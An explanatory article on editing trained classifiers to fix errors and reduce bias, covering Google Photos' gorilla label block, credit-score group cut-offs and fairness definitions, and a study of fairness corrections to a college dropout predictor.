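# Editing a trained classifier's decision rules to correct errors and reduce bias

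## What it means to edit a trained classifier

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. It might label a photograph "cat" or "kangaroo", or a patient "high risk" or "low risk". Developers usually build one by training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. Through training, the model acquires decision rules. A decision rule is either a way the output depends on some feature of the input, such as "snow counts towards snowplough", or the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Some of these rules are wrong, or wrong for one group of people, and often nobody notices until the classifier is in use. An edit deliberately changes a trained classifier's decision rules without retraining it from scratch.

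### The Google Photos label

One of the best-known edits, and one of the crudest, stopped Google's Photos app from labelling anything as a gorilla. The app, released in May 2015, tagged users' pictures by their content. Within a couple of months Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had tagged photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Yonatan Zunger, a Google executive, promised longer-term fixes, as the BBC reported in *Google apologises for Photos app's racist blunder*. These were more care over the words the app attaches to photos of people and better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

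The block was still in place eight years later. *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (The New York Times, 2023) describes searches that reporters ran on a collection of 44 images in May 2023. Google Photos found cats, kangaroos and lemurs, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection included all of them. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of labelling monkeys and apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". It is unclear whether Google has restored the labels since then.

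The edit completely fixes the error that prompted it, because an app that never uses the word "gorilla" can't apply it to a person. But it also removes every correct gorilla label, plus the correct labels for other apes and for monkeys, which had no part in Alciné's complaint. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, told The New York Times that she had supported removing the label "at least for a while", because people rarely need to label a gorilla and the insult does real damage. This seems right for a photo-search feature, where users can still find a gorilla photo by scrolling, but the same edit would be much harder to justify for a wildlife survey.

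Blocking the label also didn't address the cause of the error, which two former Google employees attributed to a training collection with too few photos of Black people. Years later, according to a person who worked at Google at the time, the company's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google had to rush out a separate fix. Nest is a different product and may well have used a different model, so this doesn't show that the same fault had survived, but changing the list of labels in Photos could not have helped with the Nest error.

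### From input to decision, and where an edit can act

A neural network that classifies images works in stages. The input is a grid of pixel values. Layer after layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives and passes them through a simple non-linear function, and what comes out near the end is a list of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand numbers, the features. The last layer then computes one raw score, or logit, for each class:

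logit for a class = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + … + a constant

A standard formula converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. For a yes-or-no question, it compares a single score with a threshold and predicts the positive class if the score is above it. Suppose one feature is large whenever there is snow in the picture, and the last layer gives that feature a positive weight for "snowplough". Snow then raises the score for "snowplough", and an engineer can identify the weight responsible. Most rules in a deep network are harder to locate, because they depend on many weights across several layers. Simpler classifiers have no hidden layers. For example, a formula that scores patients from their age and blood pressure calculates the score directly from those inputs.

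The shallowest place to intervene is the output. An editor can raise or lower a threshold, set separate thresholds for different groups, or delete a class, all without knowing what happens inside the model. Google's block amounts to an output edit because it has the same effect as fixing the gorilla score at zero for every picture, however the company implemented it. Some indirect evidence suggests that the earlier stages kept working. When New York Times reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate image-search tool, it would not name the animal but returned photos of other gorillas as visual matches. Lens apparently still computed enough from the picture to pick out gorillas.

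Output edits use only the score (and the group, if the editor includes it), so they treat inputs that match on these the same way. If a photo of a man and a photo of a gorilla both score 0.9 for "gorilla", no threshold will separate them.

One way around this is memory-based editing, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a wrapper that stores corrected examples and overrides the classifier whenever a new input is similar enough to one of them. How well this works depends on what counts as similar. A cruder filter in Google Photos shows how this can go wrong, though it applied to search words rather than images. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports one user's complaint that the app returned nothing for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" or "joints", although a search for "hemp" brought up the pictures.

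An editor with access to the weights can change the last layer instead. This changes how much each feature influences each class, but not the features themselves. It suits a classifier that relies on a spurious feature, one that occurred with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as water behind a water bird. Refitting the last layer can shift weight from the water to features that describe the bird itself, but only if the network already computes those features.

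Edits to earlier layers change the features themselves. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) illustrate the benefit with wooden wheels in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. A classifier that recognises cars partly by their wheels may fail on a car with wooden ones. An editor could try to correct "car", "scooter" and "truck" separately, or could alter one layer so that the network represents any wooden wheel as it would a standard wheel, which should help with every vehicle at once. They applied the same idea to snow on roads, among other things. But every later layer uses the altered features, so the edit can also harm predictions for classes the editor never considered.

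### Why not just retrain

The obvious alternative to editing is to collect better data and retrain the classifier. Photographs of cows mostly show them on pasture, so a classifier can learn to associate cows with grass. Correcting this through retraining would require photographs of cows in other places, which Santurkar and colleagues point out are hard to get. Retraining can also be expensive, and not everyone has the access it requires. A college or hospital that buys a classifier from a vendor may receive only its scores, without the training data or weights. Even a developer who has both may hesitate, because a retrained model can differ from the old one in unintended ways and needs to be tested again.

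More data also may not remove the fault. Santurkar and colleagues note that models pick up unintended rules even from carefully curated datasets. Part of the reason is that, on many tasks, different models reach almost the same accuracy while relying on different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Training for accuracy alone doesn't determine which of these models results, so retraining may well produce the same bad rule or a new one.

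The effect can also be an argument for retraining. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat it as an opportunity, because if many models are equally accurate, a developer can look for one that is also fair or easy to inspect without losing accuracy. That requires the data, the computing power and a way to state what a good model looks like. People who have all of these should probably consider retraining before editing, but many people with a faulty classifier don't have them.

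Fine-tuning, the usual compromise, means training an already trained model further on a small set of new examples. It can take little compute, but it is indirect: the developer chooses the examples, while the training algorithm determines which weights change and by how much. Santurkar and colleagues ask whether a model fine-tuned on cars with wooden wheels would also recognise scooters with wooden wheels, and point out that the answer isn't obvious in advance. Every other kind of edit involves the same uncertainty, so the results have to be measured.

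### Counting what an edit did

The target of an edit is the set of inputs whose predictions the editor wants to change. The most direct measure of success is the share of target errors corrected:

(errors before − errors after) ÷ errors before

Generalisation is how far the correction extends to target inputs not used to make the edit. A side effect is a change in predictions outside the target. A net score is the success rate minus the side-effect rate. Santurkar and colleagues use this formula and observe that it can fall below zero, when an edit causes more mistakes on the test images than it fixes.

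A net score can be high even when an edit causes more errors than it fixes. In an invented example, a clinic uses a classifier to flag patients for follow-up. On the records of 10,050 past patients, the classifier missed 50 people in group A who needed follow-up, and the edit targets those 50 errors. It fixes 40 of them but also turns 60 correct predictions among the other 10,000 into errors. The success rate is 80% and the side-effect rate is 0.6%, so the net score is 79.4 points, although the classifier now makes 20 more mistakes than it did before.

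The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them directly doesn't show whether an edit reduces the total number of mistakes. It does so only if it fixes more predictions inside the target than it breaks outside it. In this example, breaking more than 0.4% of the predictions outside the target, or 40 in 10,000, cancels the whole gain. Targets are often small compared with the rest of a classifier's predictions, so the tolerable rate of breakage will often be tiny.

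Comparing the number of predictions fixed and broken treats all mistakes as equally bad, and they usually aren't. Suppose the 60 broken predictions are all false alarms, each of which sends a patient to an unnecessary appointment. The edit is still worth making if missing a sick patient is more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Mitchell's defence of the gorilla block is the same kind of argument, with a far larger ratio.

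Generalisation should be reported separately. If an edit corrects the classifier's errors on 40 of 50 missed patients, including all 10 that the editor used to make the edit, then it corrects 30 of the 40 that the editor did not use. That 75% is a better estimate of the edit's success rate on future missed patients than the overall 80%.

None of these totals shows who bears the mistakes. For that one needs two error rates, computed separately for each group. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that the classifier calls positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it calls positive. Google's block took both rates to zero for the label "gorilla". Amazon Photos went wrong in the other direction in the test by The New York Times, where a search for gorillas brought up assorted other primates as well. In the clinic, if all 60 false alarms fall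 on group B, the edit does this:

| | People needing follow-up whom the classifier flags | People not needing it whom the classifier flags |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 200 of 250 (80%) | 300 of 6,000 (5%) |
| Group A, after | 240 of 250 (96%) | 300 of 6,000 (5%) |
| Group B, before | 768 of 800 (96%) | 150 of 3,000 (5%) |
| Group B, after | 768 of 800 (96%) | 210 of 3,000 (7%) |

Before the edit, the classifier missed sick people in group A far more often than in group B. After the edit, the true positive rates match, but healthy people in group B now get more false alarms than healthy people in group A. Overall accuracy hardly reflects these changes, falling only from 94.7% to 94.5%.

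Overall accuracy shows only the net effect of an edit. If an edit breaks 60 correct predictions and fixes 60 others outside the target, accuracy stays the same, although 120 people receive a different answer. Side effects are also likely to be concentrated among inputs that resemble the target, so an average over a large test set dilutes them. For their snow edit, Santurkar and colleagues therefore separately checked the 246 test images containing snow, out of 50,000.

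## Separate credit-score cut-offs for different groups

A lender whose credit score works less well for one group than for another can give each group its own cut-off. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, showed how to choose cut-offs that make error rates equal across groups with the lowest expected loss, without changing the score. Their method needs only the score, each person's group and a sample of past cases with known outcomes, so people who can't change the classifier itself can also use it.

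### Two ways to close the same gap

In an invented example, 200 people in each of two groups apply for a loan. In each group, 100 would repay and 100 would default. The lender makes an error when it refuses someone who would repay or approves someone who would default.

| Cut-off for A / for B | A: creditworthy approved | A: others approved | B: creditworthy approved | B: others approved | Total errors |
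|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 / 600 | 80 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 110 |
| 600 / 560 | 80 | 30 | 80 | 40 | 110 |
| 640 / 600 | 60 | 15 | 60 | 20 | 115 |

With a cut-off of 600 for everyone, the lender approves 80% of creditworthy people in group A but only 60% in group B, where it refuses 40 creditworthy people. The aim is to reduce those refusals. Lowering B's cut-off to 560 corrects 20 of the 40 errors, but the lender also approves 20 more people in B who default, so the total number of errors doesn't change.

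Raising A's cut-off to 640 also closes the gap, because the lender then approves 60% of creditworthy people in both groups. But it fixes none of the target errors. Everyone in B gets the same decision as before, and the lender now rejects 20 creditworthy people in A whom it would have approved under the old cut-off.

### Three definitions of parity

Whether either change counts as a success depends on which rates ought to match. Hardt and colleagues compare three requirements:

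- **Demographic parity**: the lender approves the same share of each group, P(approved | A) = P(approved | B).
- **Equal opportunity**: the true positive rates match, P(approved | creditworthy, A) = P(approved | creditworthy, B).
- **Equalized odds**: the true positive rates match and so do the false positive rates, which here are the shares of non-creditworthy applicants who get loans.

The single cut-off of 600 meets none of the three criteria. Both changes in the table achieve equal opportunity but not equalized odds, because the two groups' false positive rates still differ. The rates are 30% in A and 40% in B if the lender lowers B's cut-off, and 15% in A and 20% in B if it raises A's.

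Demographic parity is the easiest of these to check, since it doesn't require knowing who repaid. Hardt and colleagues repeat two older objections to it. A lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as it approved the same percentage of each group. It also rules out a perfect classifier whenever the groups repay at different rates, whereas equal opportunity and equalized odds always permit one.

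### Randomising between two cut-offs

Equal opportunity needs only one cut-off per group, because lowering a cut-off raises the true positive rate until it reaches the desired value. Equalized odds is harder because the lender must match both the true and false positive rates across groups by adjusting only one cut-off per group. As the cut-off falls, a group's two rates trace its ROC curve. Two groups can have the same two rates only where their curves meet, and the curves may not meet at a useful point.

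In the example, the score separates creditworthy people from others better in group A than in group B. When the lender approves 60% of creditworthy people in each group, it also approves 15% of those who are not creditworthy in A and 20% in B. No single cut-off for A would result in B's rates of 60% and 20%.

A lottery does. Suppose a cut-off of 680 would approve 50 creditworthy people and 10 others in A, while 560 would approve 90 and 50. The lender applies the 680 cut-off to a random three-quarters of group A and the 560 cut-off to the rest:

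creditworthy approved = 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 = 60

others approved = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 50 = 20

Both of A's rates now match B's at a cut-off of 600. The lender approves everyone in A above 680, refuses everyone below 560, and gives those in between a one-in-four chance of approval. An applicant in A with a score of 670, whom the lender used to approve, now has the same chance as one with 570. Total errors rise to 120, and again nobody in B gains.

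Randomising can make a group's results worse than its curve but never better. So at any given false positive rate, equalized odds limits every group to the true positive rate of the group for which the score works worst. Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because a lender can recover its losses only by predicting better for that group. This does give lenders a reason to improve the score, but until they do, applicants refused by the random draw are also harmed.

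### What parity cost in the credit-score study

Hardt and colleagues tested the definitions on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, ranging from 300 to 850, with race as the group. They counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, so a bad loan costs it about 4.6 times as much as turning away a good customer. They then found the most profitable cut-offs under each definition.

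| Rule | What it equalises | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable cut-off for each group | Nothing | 100% |
| One cut-off for everyone | The cut-off | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | Approval rate | 69.8% |

The single cut-off cost the lender almost nothing, but it made Black applicants who would have repaid much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would have repaid. Demographic parity reversed that gap. Equal opportunity removed it and cost the lender 7.2% of the profit, less than a quarter of what demographic parity cost. Equalized odds cost 19.8% because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's better accuracy among white applicants. It also made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid.

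The order of these costs is probably more informative than the percentages. At the common cut-off of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of default on an individual new loan was only about 2%. Hardt and colleagues chose the broader measure partly because it makes the differences between the definitions easier to see. *Fairness in Credit Scoring* (2021) criticises the study for not examining the trade-off between profit and fairness. That seems slightly harsh given the profit figures, but those figures all describe exact parity, so they don't show a lender how much profit it would keep by closing half the gap.

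Equal error rates also don't establish that a score is fair. Hardt and colleagues construct two cases with the same error rates that no test using only scores, groups and outcomes can tell apart. In one, the score relies on something like the language a person speaks at home, which reveals their group but has no direct bearing on repayment. In the other, it relies on income, which affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Many people would call the first score discriminatory but hesitate to say the same of the second. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, and recommend their edit only when better data and better features are no longer an option.

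### The levelling-down objection

Raising A's cut-off to 640 satisfies equal opportunity just as well as lowering B's to 560, but it helps nobody in B. Philosophers call this levelling down. Parfit (1991) argued in *Equality or priority* that if equality is valuable in itself, a world where everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world where some people are better off. Most people find this conclusion hard to accept.

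The usual reply is that equality can be one value among several. Someone who cares about both equality and welfare can say that raising A's cut-off is better in one respect but worse overall. The philosopher Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, argues that the objection is less devastating than many have thought. So one can value equality without recommending the 640 cut-off, especially when the 560 cut-off achieves the same equality without taking away anyone's loan.

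An algorithm designed only to equalise rates at the lowest cost doesn't take these values into account. If both kinds of error count equally, lowering B's cut-off costs 110 and raising A's costs 115, so the algorithm lowers B's. If a bad loan costs 1.2 times as much as refusing a good customer, the totals become 124 and 122, so it raises A's instead. A small change in the lender's costs therefore determines whether 20 creditworthy people in B gain loans or 20 in A lose them.

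Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that standard fairness methods tend to level down. These methods look for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the parity requirement. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the classifier is least sure, and both groups contain such cases. So the methods typically turn uncertain refusals into approvals in the worse-off group and uncertain approvals into refusals in the better-off one.

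To check this, they ran example code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. With Fairlearn they used census data on income, allowed a more complex model than the original example did, and imposed three different parity requirements in turn. Each time, the gap closed partly because the better-off group's rate fell. The AI Fairness 360 example, on German credit data, gave the same result. Tests on two standard datasets don't establish how often this happens in deployed systems. The usual way of reporting results would also hide it, because a single figure for the gap doesn't show which group's rate changed.

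How much this matters depends on the decision. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and misses future cases at a higher rate among Black patients than among white patients. Changing some uncertain "low risk" predictions to "high risk" for Black patients catches more cancers but requires extra scans. Changing "high risk" predictions to "low risk" for white patients also narrows the gap, but it leaves some of them without follow-up for a cancer the system would have caught.

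Their remedy is to require a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. If the lender must approve at least 80% of creditworthy applicants in each group, the 560 cut-off for B passes and the 640 cut-off for A fails. *OxonFair* (2024) describes a toolkit that can, for instance, require a classifier to find at least 70% of the positive cases in every group. But somebody has to choose the minimum. A minimum of 50% would still have allowed the lender to raise A's cut-off, and a minimum of 100% could force it to approve nearly everyone.

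If the lender has money for only 190 loans, the number it makes with a single cut-off of 600, any extra loans to B mean fewer loans to A. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) separates losses of this kind from avoidable levelling down. The distinction seems right, because here A's loss makes B's gain possible. Levelling up is also not always good for the people who get the extra loans. Of the 40 extra borrowers in B at a cut-off of 560, 20 default, and some of them might have been better off if the lender had refused them.

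### When groups have different base rates

In the example so far, half of each group is creditworthy. If this share, called the base rate, differs between groups, an editor generally can't achieve all the forms of parity at once.

Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants in A are creditworthy but only 50 of the 200 in B are, and the lender achieves equalized odds with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. In A it approves 60 creditworthy people and 20 others, which is 40% of the group. In B it approves 30 creditworthy people and 30 others, which is 30% of the group, so demographic parity fails. Approved applicants also repay at different rates, 75% in A and 50% in B.

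The algebra for demographic parity is short. A group's approval rate is

base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate

so under equalized odds the gap in approval rates between the groups is

(A's base rate − B's base rate) × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If two groups repay at different rates, and the cut-offs give both groups the same true and false positive rates, then their approval rates can be equal only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. The lender would then be just as likely to approve applicants who would default as those who would repay, which is no better than approving people at random.

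Chouldechova proved in 2017 that several common fairness measures can't all be satisfied at once when base rates differ between groups, except under narrow conditions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showed in 2016 that a calibrated score, one where 650 implies the same chance of repayment in every group, does not in general satisfy equalized odds. So a lender that moves its cut-offs to equalise error rates will usually have to give up another kind of equality, whichever cut-offs it chooses.

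These theorems are about exact parity. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, Jiang and Dobriban (2025) randomly mixed cut-offs within each group to keep the gaps between groups small on three measures at once: approval rates, error rates, and the share of positive predictions that are correct. They did this on one criminal-justice dataset and one income dataset, and lost little more accuracy than the best possible method would have. On other data, the size of the smallest achievable gaps will depend on how far apart the base rates are and how good the score is.

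### Do more elaborate methods do better?

Hundreds of papers after 2016 proposed more complicated ways to equalise error rates, by altering the training data or the training process. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) tested whether any of them beat moving the cut-offs. They trained about 11,000 models on six datasets laid out in rows and columns, five from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and one from a survey of medical spending. For each census dataset, they compared 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, with 50 settings of each.

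Earlier comparisons often gave competing fairness methods different underlying models, so a method could look better just because its model was better. They also compared exact parity from adjusted cut-offs with looser parity from other methods. Cruz and Hardt addressed the first problem by "unprocessing" every model, which means choosing the group cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy, regardless of parity. This showed how good each underlying score was. To address the second, they took the model with the most accurate score and found its best cut-offs for each permitted gap in error rates, from zero upwards.

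At every size of gap, on every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others, within the statistical uncertainty. A 2016 proof by Hardt and colleagues had given some reason to expect this. It showed that if a score is close to the best possible one, the classifier they derive from it is close to the best that satisfies equalized odds. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the theory to a much wider range of fairness measures, including ones that count how a decision affects people. The best trade-offs are still group-specific cut-offs on the probability of success, but for some measures these include upper limits, so that the rule prefers people who are less likely to succeed.

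One limitation of the 2023 test is that Moritz Hardt also co-wrote the original method, but Cruz and Hardt published their code and results and searched extensively for good settings of the rival methods. A bigger limitation is that the test used large tables of data and not images or text, where a model's score may be much further from the best possible. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate underlying score came from a model trained with a fairness method. For a lender, this means trying several kinds of training and keeping the most accurate score before setting the cut-offs.

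### When the edit makes disparity worse

A less controlled test gave messier results. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, September 2026) applied Fairlearn's tool for setting group cut-offs in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, lending, healthcare and education. Narla set the tool to aim for demographic parity and measured disparity mainly as the gap between the highest and lowest group rates of positive predictions.

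Disparity fell in 9 of the 14 cases (each one model on one dataset) where it started above 20 percentage points, and rose in 3 of the 4 where it started below 5. In one of the best results, the disparity for a law-school model fell from 35.1 points to 3.0. The three increases were small: 0.9 points to 3.1 and 0.5 to 1.6 for loans to farm businesses, and 1.8 to 1.9 for consumer loans. All three disparities stayed well under the 10 points that researchers often treat as acceptable. Narla's advice to measure the disparity before trying to correct it is sensible, but four cases from two datasets are weak evidence that the edit usually increases disparity when a classifier is already nearly fair.

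The five failures among the high-disparity cases are mostly due to how Narla measured disparity. Four involved datasets with tiny groups. The criminal-justice test data, for example, contained seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and the gap between the highest and lowest group can depend on that one person. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, disparity fell in 13 of the 14 cases.

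In the remaining failure, the cut-offs did not generalise to new students. The tool had chosen them on the same records used to train the model, a random forest (a model built from many decision trees) that predicted students' results. The model fitted those records perfectly, so its scores there were a poor guide to its scores for new students, and the gap on new students grew from 23.5 points to 36.3. When Narla chose the cut-offs on records held back from training, the gap shrank to 0.7 points. Cruz and Hardt had also used separate records for this step, along with far larger datasets, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Five of the 14 cases come from one law-school dataset that Narla used twice. Counting it once changes the original 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12.

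In the consumer-loan data, one model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the edit, the ratio was 0.97, close to parity, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, up from under 4%, when only 20% actually defaulted. The edit may not be the only cause of this increase, because the tool also switched to a different measure of accuracy when it set the cut-offs, and Narla didn't test that change separately.

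Narla also found that identical runs gave different answers, even with the random seed of every underlying model fixed. This happened because Fairlearn chooses randomly between cut-offs using a separate seed, which Narla's code had not set. Setting it made the results repeatable. With the seed unset, a working loan system could refuse an applicant on Monday and approve them on Tuesday with the same score.

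### Same score, different answer

Even without a lottery, group cut-offs can lead to different decisions for people with the same score. If the cut-off is 600 for group A and 560 for group B, an applicant with a score of 580 is refused a loan in A but gets one in B. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a conflict between parity across groups and the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions.

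Separate cut-offs are also a legal problem. Under US law, treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex is called disparate treatment. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids this in lending, so a lender with openly race-based cut-offs would risk a lawsuit. In hiring, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 explicitly bars employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex on employment tests. The EU's AI Act has a new Article 4a, part of an amendment that IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* dates to 27 July 2026. The article doesn't cover the cut-offs themselves, but it lets providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they may do so only if other data, including synthetic or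 anonymised data, would not work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions suit a one-off check much better than group cut-offs, which require the lender to know every new applicant's group.

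## A college's dropout predictor that could be corrected only from outside

Many colleges use early warning systems to predict which new students are unlikely to finish, so that advisers can contact them first. Colleges usually buy these systems from vendors, and the contracts generally forbid them to inspect or change the model. If a college finds that the predictions are worse for some groups, it can adjust little except the model's outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such corrections on the records of a public college in Ontario and found that none made the system consistently fairer.

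### A stand-in for the vendor's model

The researchers couldn't run the corrections on the vendor's live system, so they built a substitute from decision trees, the kind of model the college's software had selected. They had records of 168,550 first-semester students, 97,599 domestic and 70,951 international. They used half of the records to train the model, a quarter to set up the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 to test them. The model's 46 inputs included school grades, programme, first language, part of the postal code, age and gender. Students counted as successful only if they completed the programme in the time allowed, so transferring elsewhere counted the same as failing.

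They then treated the finished model as closed, so no correction could involve inspecting or retraining it. Five of the six corrections used only the scores, each student's group and past outcomes, the same kinds of data a lender needs to set group cut-offs. The sixth, called bias mitigation, also used the college's student records to train a second model.

In this study, "positive" means "predicted to succeed". A false positive is therefore a struggling student who gets no adviser appointment, and the false positive rate is the share of struggling students that the system misses. A false negative is a successful student who takes an appointment someone else needed and who may feel singled out.

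Before testing the corrections, McConvey and colleagues calibrated the scores so that, for example, about 70% of students with a score of 0.7 would succeed. This step alone meant that fewer struggling students would get help. The share that the model missed rose from 37.4% to 43.8% among domestic students and from 41.3% to 56.3% among international students. The gap between the two groups grew from about 4 percentage points to more than 12, which the researchers describe as widening slightly. The misses probably rose because the researchers had added artificial records of unsuccessful students to balance the training data, which would have made the uncalibrated scores too pessimistic.

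### Six corrections

The last three columns show how many of the 42,138 test predictions each correction changed when the researchers applied it to age, gender and residency in turn.

| Correction | How it works | Age | Gender | Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Searches for one cut-off for everyone that balances parity and accuracy | 1,189 | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Fits a formula for each group that turns the score into a new probability | 23 | 0 | 0 |
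| Reject option | Relabels students near the cut-off according to their group | 1,693 | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Bias scores | Guesses a student's group from the score and reverses the predictions that seem most tied to it | 0 | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions | 86 | 0 | 706 |
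| Group-balanced conformal prediction | Sets a cut-off for each group so that about half its members count as likely to succeed | 14,326 | 14,329 | 15,485 |

They also tried a seventh method, xOrder, but it handles only two groups at a time, and comparing domestic with international students would have taken months of computing.

For age, the results were as follows. Each cell gives the true positive rate and then the false positive rate, in per cent.

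| | Under 25 | 25 to 35 | Over 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration | 88.3 / 33.9 | 95.3 / 54.3 | 94.5 / 61.9 |
| Calibrated model | 93.8 / 43.0 | 97.9 / 62.1 | 96.6 / 66.8 |
| GetFair | 95.8 / 49.0 | 98.8 / 67.3 | 97.9 / 71.0 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 93.8 / 42.9 | 97.9 / 62.1 | 96.8 / 68.1 |
| Reject option | 89.9 / 36.0 | 96.3 / 55.9 | 95.0 / 63.0 |
| Bias scores | No change | No change | No change |
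| Bias mitigation | No change | No change | No change |
| Conformal prediction | 63.1 / 12.1 | 57.8 / 12.5 | 56.3 / 15.5 |

The calibrated model misses two-thirds of struggling students over 35, compared with 43% of those under 25. Older students succeed more often (about 82% versus 70% for under-25s, inferred from the published rates), so the model tends to give them high scores, even those who later drop out.

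Only conformal prediction brought these rates close together. It also found far more of the struggling students, but it did so by flagging half of all students, including 37% of the successful under-25s, up from 6%. At a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, each adviser would have about 100 flagged students in the first weeks of term. GetFair lowered the cut-off for predicting success for everyone. This made the rate of predicted success slightly more equal across age groups, but GetFair missed more struggling students in every group.

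### Relabelling students near the cut-off

The reject option changes predictions only where the model is least sure. It works like this:

1. Choose a band of scores around the cut-off. Here the cut-off is 0.5 and the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6.
2. Leave every prediction outside the band alone.
3. Decide which group is disadvantaged.
4. Inside the band, predict success for everyone in the disadvantaged group and failure for everyone else.

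This is the same as giving the disadvantaged group a cut-off of 0.4 and everyone else a cut-off of 0.6. Unlike the group cut-offs that Hardt and colleagues derived for equalized odds, these cut-offs don't depend on past outcomes, so there is no reason to expect any error rate to match between the groups.

Step 3 caused most of the trouble. In McConvey and colleagues' version, the smallest group counts as the disadvantaged one. For age, that was the 778 test students whose age the college didn't know. Everyone else with a borderline score went onto the advisers' list, which is why both rates fell in all three age groups.

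Both the reject option and bias mitigation treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, which for residency was international students. The model already predicted success for 91.6% of them, compared with 75.6% of domestic students. The reject option widened this gap from 16 points to 21, and bias mitigation widened it to 20. Bias mitigation made 706 changes, all of which moved international students off the advisers' list, and the share of struggling international students that the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%. The published rates imply that about 580 of the 706 were struggling, so bias mitigation made more than four correct predictions wrong for each wrong one it corrected.

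For age and gender, the smallest group also had the lowest rate of predicted success, so the same rule worked there. The researchers then re-ran both corrections on residency, this time treating the group with the lowest predicted success rate as disadvantaged. The reject option now narrowed the gap to about 9 points, but bias mitigation changed nothing because its later steps also assume that the disadvantaged group is a minority.

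Whether the original rule favoured the advantaged group depends on whether being flagged is good for a student. If a flag is mainly a stigma, international students had the advantage, and both corrections added to it. If a flag brings help, struggling international students were already served worse, since the model missed 56% of them, compared with 44% of struggling domestic students.

The counts for the reject option make the choice of disadvantaged group look even less obvious. With international students as the disadvantaged group, the rates imply that the edit put about 450 more struggling domestic students on the list and took about 50 struggling international students off it. It also flagged about 580 more successful students overall. With domestic students as the disadvantaged group, the system missed about 510 more struggling domestic students and about 280 fewer struggling international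 ones. This second version narrowed the gap but left more struggling students without help in total. McConvey and colleagues accept that neither a group's size nor its predicted success rate settles who is disadvantaged, and suggest that colleges work this out with students and staff.

### The 154 students of unknown gender

The college's data put non-binary students, students who preferred not to state their gender and students with missing records into one category. This category held 154 of the 168,550 students, 42 of them in the test data. The published rates correspond to 18 who succeeded and 24 who didn't. The model correctly predicted success for 12 of the 18, or 66.7%, compared with more than 93% of successful women and men.

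That disparity may be serious, but the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from 43% to 88%, and a different prediction for a single student would move the rate by almost 6 points. With so few students, it is also hard to tell whether a correction works. The reject option raised the true positive rate to 72.2% by adding one correct prediction out of 18, but it also moved three more struggling students off the advisers' list.

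Fitting a separate formula for this group didn't help either. With so few examples, the decoupled method produced roughly the formula it used for everyone and changed no predictions. More records would make the estimates steadier but might not produce a useful correction, because the people in this category may have little in common except how the college recorded them.

### The charge of fairness theatre

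McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the figures on a college's dashboard converge but the errors that affect students and advisers stay the same or get worse. The term doesn't imply deliberate deception, and they don't apply it to corrections that change almost nothing.

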